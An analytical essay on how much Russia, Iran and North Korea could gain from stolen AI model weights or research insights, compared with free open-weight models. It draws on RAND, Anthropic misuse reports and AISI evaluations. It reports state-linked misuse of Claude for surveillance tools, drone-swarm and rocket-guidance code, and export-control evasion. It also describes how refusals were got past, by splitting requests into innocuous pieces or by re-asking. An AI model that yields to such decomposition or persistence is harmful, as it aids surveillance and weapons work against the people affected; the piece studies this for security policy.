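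The developer won't help a thief who has stolen its weights if something breaks. This matters less than it would for a lithography machine, since weights don't wear out and the thief can load a fresh copy. But a country that got its servers through smugglers would have trouble getting spare parts as they wore out.

### How much the missing parts matter

Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND centre that produced the 2024 report, thinks these gaps matter little. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he agreed that a thief would still need some computing power, the architecture and some knowledge of machine learning, but called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. RAND's 2026 report agrees that weights give a thief immediate capability, but Nevo co-wrote it, so it is not independent support for his view.

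Nevo described the computing power needed for inference as negligible. That is true for someone with a few questions, and the thief who worried him most, one who uses a model to do something terrible, might not need many answers. A state that wanted to run thousands of agents would need substantial computing power.

Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models appears. Nevo replied that it depends on how they are used. In a contest between countries for the best models, older weights are worth less, though he thought stealing them might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A model that can help someone do serious harm remains just as dangerous after a better one comes out.

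Banerjee sees less to gain from stealing a model that is already on the market. Russia, for example, has too few chips to sell access to a stolen model more cheaply than OpenAI does. A thief might be able to sell the weights to another government for more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

Much of the disagreement between Nevo and Banerjee comes from what they compare theft with. Nevo compares a state that has stolen weights with one that would have to train a model itself, while Banerjee compares it with one that can download somebody else's. Banerjee's comparison is usually the better one now, because any state can get an open-weight model that trails the best public ones by months, not years. Stealing a public model therefore puts a state ahead by about that many months. Nevo's concern is more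 convincing for a dangerous ability that no published model has yet.

Both arguments are compatible with a larger gain from stealing unreleased models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are the real risk to American interests, because companies are still developing and testing their most advanced systems. Banerjee adds that such a model would be especially valuable if it sped up AI research, and imagines one that makes its owner's research five times faster.

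A stolen model that made thinking and programming five times faster would speed up research as a whole by less than that, especially for a thief with few chips, because researchers must also wait for experiments to run. If they spend half their time waiting, work that took ten months would take six, one for thinking and programming and five for waiting. If a laboratory has so few chips that waiting takes up nine of the ten months, the model would save less than one month. It may also propose better experiments, so that fewer are necessary, but the laboratory would still have to run them.

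### Insights multiply the computing power a state has

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights as force multipliers for computing power and data. If *C* is the computation a laboratory has available and *A* is how efficiently its methods use that computation, its effective computation is *A* × *C*. A stolen insight increases *A* but not *C*.

Suppose a leading company has 100 units of computing power for training and a weaker state has one. The state steals a technique that halves the computation needed to train a given model, which doubles the training it can do with its one unit. The company already uses the technique, so it can still do 100 times as much training as the state. A rival with 50 units would also double the training it could do, and could train a model close to the company's best.

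Insights also go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 that found better methods halved the computation required for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a technique that halves the computation once equals roughly eight months of average progress. But if somebody publishes the technique or the thief's own engineers discover it within three months of the theft, the thief gains only a three-month head start. Ideas can lose most of their value within a few weeks or keep it for much longer.

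This supports the view that insights help capable states more than weak ones. The difference between insights and weights is smaller, though, when the insight is compact. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. It is so simple that an overheard phone call could have leaked it. A team that already trained language models would have needed little more than the idea, as Britain's rivals did with the Dreadnought. Competitors can also learn some ideas without breaking in. Once companies had shown that models do better when they reason at length before answering, others knew what to try.

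Some insights improve a finished model with a little further training, or make it run better on the same chips, so the thief does not have to train a new model from scratch. A state could apply one of them to an open-weight model. If it had enough servers for 1,000 agents and stole a method that halved the computing power and memory each agent uses, it could soon run about 2,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these techniques may deserve particular attention because they are fairly cheap and easy to apply, even for small teams.

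A complete training recipe might also save a capable thief a lot of money. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models that competed with leading American ones on several tests, using about a tenth as much computing power and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to its methods. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

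With the full recipe, a thief could in principle skip most of the experiments and pay for little more than the final run. Any of the three governments could afford the $5.6 million, though it would also need someone willing to rent or sell it the chips. But DeepSeek's engineers had learned from those experiments how to tell when a run was going wrong, and a team without that experience might ruin several runs before one succeeded. A recipe written for one company's chips also might not work well on another's.

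### From an answer to a working product

Stolen model weights shorten the step from stealing information to understanding it, because a user can ask the model questions in ordinary language. But the user still has to test the model's advice. If a model explains how to improve a vaccine process, somebody has to try the change in a bioreactor and, as at R-Pharm, wait weeks for the result.

A stolen model might suggest alloys for a fighter engine or a submarine reactor, or find a mistake in a drawing, but the state would still need a foundry to cast the metal and a place to test the result. Foundries and test sites matter least when the product is information, such as a computer program, a translation or a plan for a cyberattack. A state with few factories could start using a stolen model to produce these within days.

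A state might be able to use some stolen research almost as quickly as stolen weights, and codebreaking is a good example. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the US government disclosed in December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries that could threaten widely used encryption. The NSA, the American agency responsible for codebreaking, says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A state that stole such a discovery would need mathematicians, programmers and perhaps a lot of computing power to use it, but it wouldn't need a factory.

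A stolen model could also make other stolen material more useful, because it can translate and sort documents far faster than people can. It might answer some of the questions that the thief cannot ask the victim's engineers. It would be less helpful with knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the precaution in assembling centrifuges that Iranian engineers had to discover for themselves. An open-weight model can do much of this too, so the thief again gains only what the stolen model does better.

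### No confirmed theft by a state

As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). RAND's 2024 report counted at least one frontier model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. The models were from Meta and the French company Mistral, and the report did not blame a state for either leak.

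The best-known American accusations against China concern distillation, in which a company sends a model millions of questions and uses the answers to train another model to behave like it. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused China-based groups of doing this on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described these campaigns as break-ins to American networks, but asking a commercial service questions does not require a break-in and does not give the company the weights. The article reported Kratsios's view that the resulting models cannot match the originals' full capabilities.

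The NSA and two other American agencies later issued a joint advisory that described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. China dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A company that distils a model still needs chips and engineers to train its own, so distillation suits Chinese companies much better than it would suit North Korea.

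A theft of weights is plausible. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) cites a Financial Times report that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on RAND's scale. The third level is meant to stop criminals, not the most skilled government hackers. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had also said in its own August risk report that its security was inadequate against such attackers.

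The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Banerjee points out that if a thief sold access to the model, the developer could probably recognise it. But if an intelligence service ran it on a few servers for its own analysts, there would be no product for outsiders to examine, and the developer would still have its own copy.

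## What the three states have done with AI models they can download or rent

With no confirmed theft to study, the next best test is what Russia, Iran and North Korea have done with open-weight models, which give them the same kind of file a thief would take, for free. A slightly better stolen model would probably not change much for a state that has gained little from the free ones, while a state that has gained a lot already has most of what theft could bring it. This test is limited because a stolen model might succeed at an important task that every free model fails.

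A state can also rent a model by sending its questions over the internet to a developer, who keeps the weights, can see the questions and can close the account. Most of the public evidence on how these states use AI comes from one such developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and reports on accounts it has caught breaking its rules. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own servers needs no account with a developer, so this evidence is likely to miss secret military programs and the most careful users.

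### Russian companies and Russian spies

Russian businesses rely heavily on foreign models. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed only 54 percent of the tokens on the company's AI platform for businesses, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen models processed 21.2 percent, DeepSeek's 13.5 percent, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5 percent. On a platform owned by the telecoms company MTS, use of Chinese models grew 11-fold compared with all of 2025. People in the industry cited low prices and good quality, and said sanctions make Western models harder to pay for.

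Some Russian companies adapt foreign weights. T-Bank made its T-Pro 2.0 model by training a Qwen model further on Russian text. It spent about 120 million rubles (roughly $1.5 million), and the model needs half the computing power of its Chinese counterparts because it splits Russian text into tokens more efficiently, according to www1.ru's *T-Bank Launches Russian Language Model T-Pro 2.0* (2025). Training a model from scratch is harder, and Sber, Russia's largest bank, has done so with two new GigaChat models, according to Business Report's *Europe’s largest open-source AI release* (2025). Russia therefore has engineers who could probably use a stolen training method, not just a stolen model.

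Computing power limits Russian companies more than skill does. Chervonenkis, a Yandex supercomputer that was Russia's fastest when it entered the international rankings in 2021, has 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Under the memory assumptions used earlier for a trillion-parameter model, it could run almost 2,800 agents at once. But a training run of 4,000 chip-years would occupy the whole machine for two and a half years. The United States has barred sales of such chips to Russia since 2022. The ban hurts a Russian company trying to train a frontier model much more than one trying to run somebody else's.

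Russian spies have used a rented model to make sense of stolen research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that it links to Midnight Blizzard (Microsoft's name for APT29), the hackers Britain accused of targeting vaccine developers in 2020. The group used Claude throughout its operations against more than 20 organisations. It stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, working out the product's architecture, bill of materials and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product.

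A few days is quick for the absorption step, though nobody knows how long the same people would have needed without Claude. There is no public evidence that a Russian factory has used what they learned.

Claude also helped a Russian buyer look for complementary inputs. A man who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used it to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong and to write emails that hid who the goods were for. The goods included German magnetic sensors and several thousand wafers for solar cells in spacecraft. A model can do much of the paperwork involved in getting such goods past export controls, though it can't make them.

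Renting a model can expose a state's own secrets. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had been passing some customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. Some of these requests came from an IT worker handling data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and included working login details for a government database. A state that runs a model on its own computers, whether it downloaded or stole the weights, avoids this risk.

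### Iranian surveillance software

Iran has much less known computing power than Russia. Its Simorgh supercomputer, which opened in 2021, reached about 0.56 petaflops (560 trillion calculations a second), against 21.5 for Chervonenkis. American sanctions bar sales of advanced chips to Iran, and there is no reliable public count of smuggled ones. Like T-Bank, Iranian developers have saved computing power by further training existing models. In 2024, for example, the company Part made a Persian-language model called Dorna from a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform that was supposed to keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet.

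Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but Iranian users got around this with foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. Two linked units associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 Claude accounts. One unit, in the city of Qom, had Claude write software to unmask users of messaging apps and collect the identities of people on social networks. The other belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. A different Iranian user used public sources to compile handbooks on the positions of American warships.

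Both units already fed a central database of files on Iranian citizens, so they had an existing system to connect their software to. They fully applied the technology without needing a factory.

The developer's safeguards made this work harder but did not stop it. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but refused less consistently when the user split a project into small, innocent-looking pieces.

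A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the intelligence service of Mali, which has far less industry than Iran. The finished system covers about 25 million SIM cards and writes its reports with a model installed on local machines. When Anthropic banned the consultant, he could no longer use Claude for programming, but the surveillance system kept working because the state runs that model itself.

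### North Korean workers who could not do their jobs alone

North Korea's computing power is unknown. UN sanctions have banned sales of machinery and electronic equipment to the country since 2017, so any AI chips it has were probably smuggled in. Its scientists have published research on using machine learning in war games and in keeping nuclear reactors safe, but these papers are weak evidence of which AI models the country can run.

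North Korea may not need much hardware to run a useful model. In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards perform as well as the best models from a year earlier or less. A smuggler can carry a few of these cards in a suitcase, so export controls are much better at stopping North Korea from running thousands of agents than from running one.

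The best evidence of what AI has done for North Korea involves rented models. For years the country has sent out programmers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and the FBI estimates that they earn the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) found that many of those using Claude passed interviews and kept their jobs even though they did not seem able to write code, fix errors or even write a professional email without it. One asked how to set up a project he had been given, and another asked what an emoticon meant.

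| Use of Claude by the North Korean workers | Share |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61 percent |
| General programming | 26 percent |
| Preparing for interviews | 10 percent |
| Programming servers | 3 percent |

North Korea used to train these workers for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic's conclusion that AI had effectively removed this limit seems too strong, because the company could see only what the workers asked. Competent programmers also ask basic questions about unfamiliar tools, and workers who rarely needed help would have asked little. Most of the work was also of a common kind, and models are trained on many examples of it. But even if only some of the workers were as unskilled as they seemed, a model replaced years of training for them, and employers paid for their work.

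### Where a model can replace skill

Programming is unusually easy for a model to take over. A worker who does not understand a piece of code can run it, copy the error message back to the model and try again within a minute. Physical work gives slower feedback, as R-Pharm found with its six-week batches, and the person at the bench has to notice what went wrong before they can ask the model about it.

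Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a demanding procedure in virology. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

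| Result | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 (5.2 percent) | 5 (6.6 percent) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |

So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The result is compatible with anything from the models making success only a quarter as likely to making it more than twice as likely. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but this too could be chance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the trial tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The models were less helpful with a task that required designing DNA, because they often made errors that a novice could not recognise.

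Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. This seems consistent with Collins's work, in which laser builders also learned best from people who already had a working laser. A video shows how someone holds the instrument, but a written answer leaves that out unless the reader knows to ask.

The trial is a poor guide to a state program because its conditions were better in one way and worse in another. The novices had a fully equipped laboratory and lacked only skill, whereas North Korea also lacks equipment and ingredients. But the novices were undergraduates with eight weeks to do the work. A government would use trained biologists, who could spot more of the model's mistakes and might gain more from its good advice, or might need it less.

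The models are also well over a year old. In an Epoch AI test in which models reason about the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs of half-built pieces, scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. A model that can see from a photograph that a part is the wrong way round could catch some of the errors that the novices missed. However, flat-pack furniture is much easier to understand than a failing batch of cells, and the test did not measure whether people built anything faster.

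Weapons projects show a similar divide between code and hardware. A group in northern Yemen, where the Iran-backed Houthi movement controls most of the territory, used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. Its members ran several copies at once and had one write code, another do research and a third review the code. They then test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had produced a working weapon.

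One failed launch is weak evidence about the software's value, since expert rocket programs also have failures. With the model, the group could rewrite its code in an afternoon, but it still needed another rocket to find out whether the new code was better. In all the weapons-development cases that Anthropic described, including this one, the users already had the hardware and some experience with it.

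Russia has more to gain from this kind of help because it already makes drones in large numbers. In May 2026 a small team of Russian freelancers began using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets without a human. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. They claimed to have government funding, which Anthropic could not verify. If the software worked, existing factories could build drones that use it with few changes, because software was the missing part. Software would not help Russia's chip industry in the same way, because that industry lacks a lithography machine.

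### How far ahead a stolen model would put them

The value of stealing a public model depends on how soon a free one will be as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by 3 December the best closed model scored 368.

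The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a thief's advantage depends partly on lucky timing.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

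| What the comparison measured | Date | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Even these figures may overstate how good the free models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions and put the gap at four to six months on public questions, but eight to ten months on secret ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, or on similar ones, which would improve their test scores more than their performance on other tasks.

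For most of the work described here, a lead of three to six months in AI models makes little difference. The North Korean workers managed with 2025 models, which free models have since surpassed. Such a lead also matters little for writing ordinary surveillance software.

Theft would also free a state from the developer's monitoring, which is an advantage over renting a model but not over downloading one. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Theft would let a state run the newest model in private, whereas at present it has to either accept monitoring or use an older model.

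The gap between open-weight and closed models matters most in hacking, where a few months can decide who finds a flaw first. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A state that stole one of those models would deprive defenders of that time. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had already made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that is restricted. But CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so the restrictions were probably still giving defenders some time.

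Free models are dangerous even when nothing is stolen, though. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which any of the three states could afford.

Free models are this close to the frontier partly because their developers have copied closed ones. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and said that Alibaba had used such material to train recent Qwen models. Qwen is the most popular foreign model on Yandex's platform, so Russian companies may already be getting some of Claude's abilities through it. If American developers stop this copying, free models could fall further behind, which would make stealing weights more attractive.

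Stealing an unreleased model could put a thief further ahead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and nobody outside knows how much earlier. If a company used a new model internally for five months before selling it, and free models caught up three months after that, a thief who took the weights on the first day would be eight months ahead of anyone relying on free models. If the company never released the model, other developers could not copy its answers, and the lead might last longer.

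How much a state could do with those months would depend on its chips. Russia could run thousands of copies for programming and research, if it were willing to take its largest machines away from other users. Iran and North Korea could probably run far fewer. But a search for flaws in widely used software can start with a few servers, and North Korea already has skilled hackers who could use the results.
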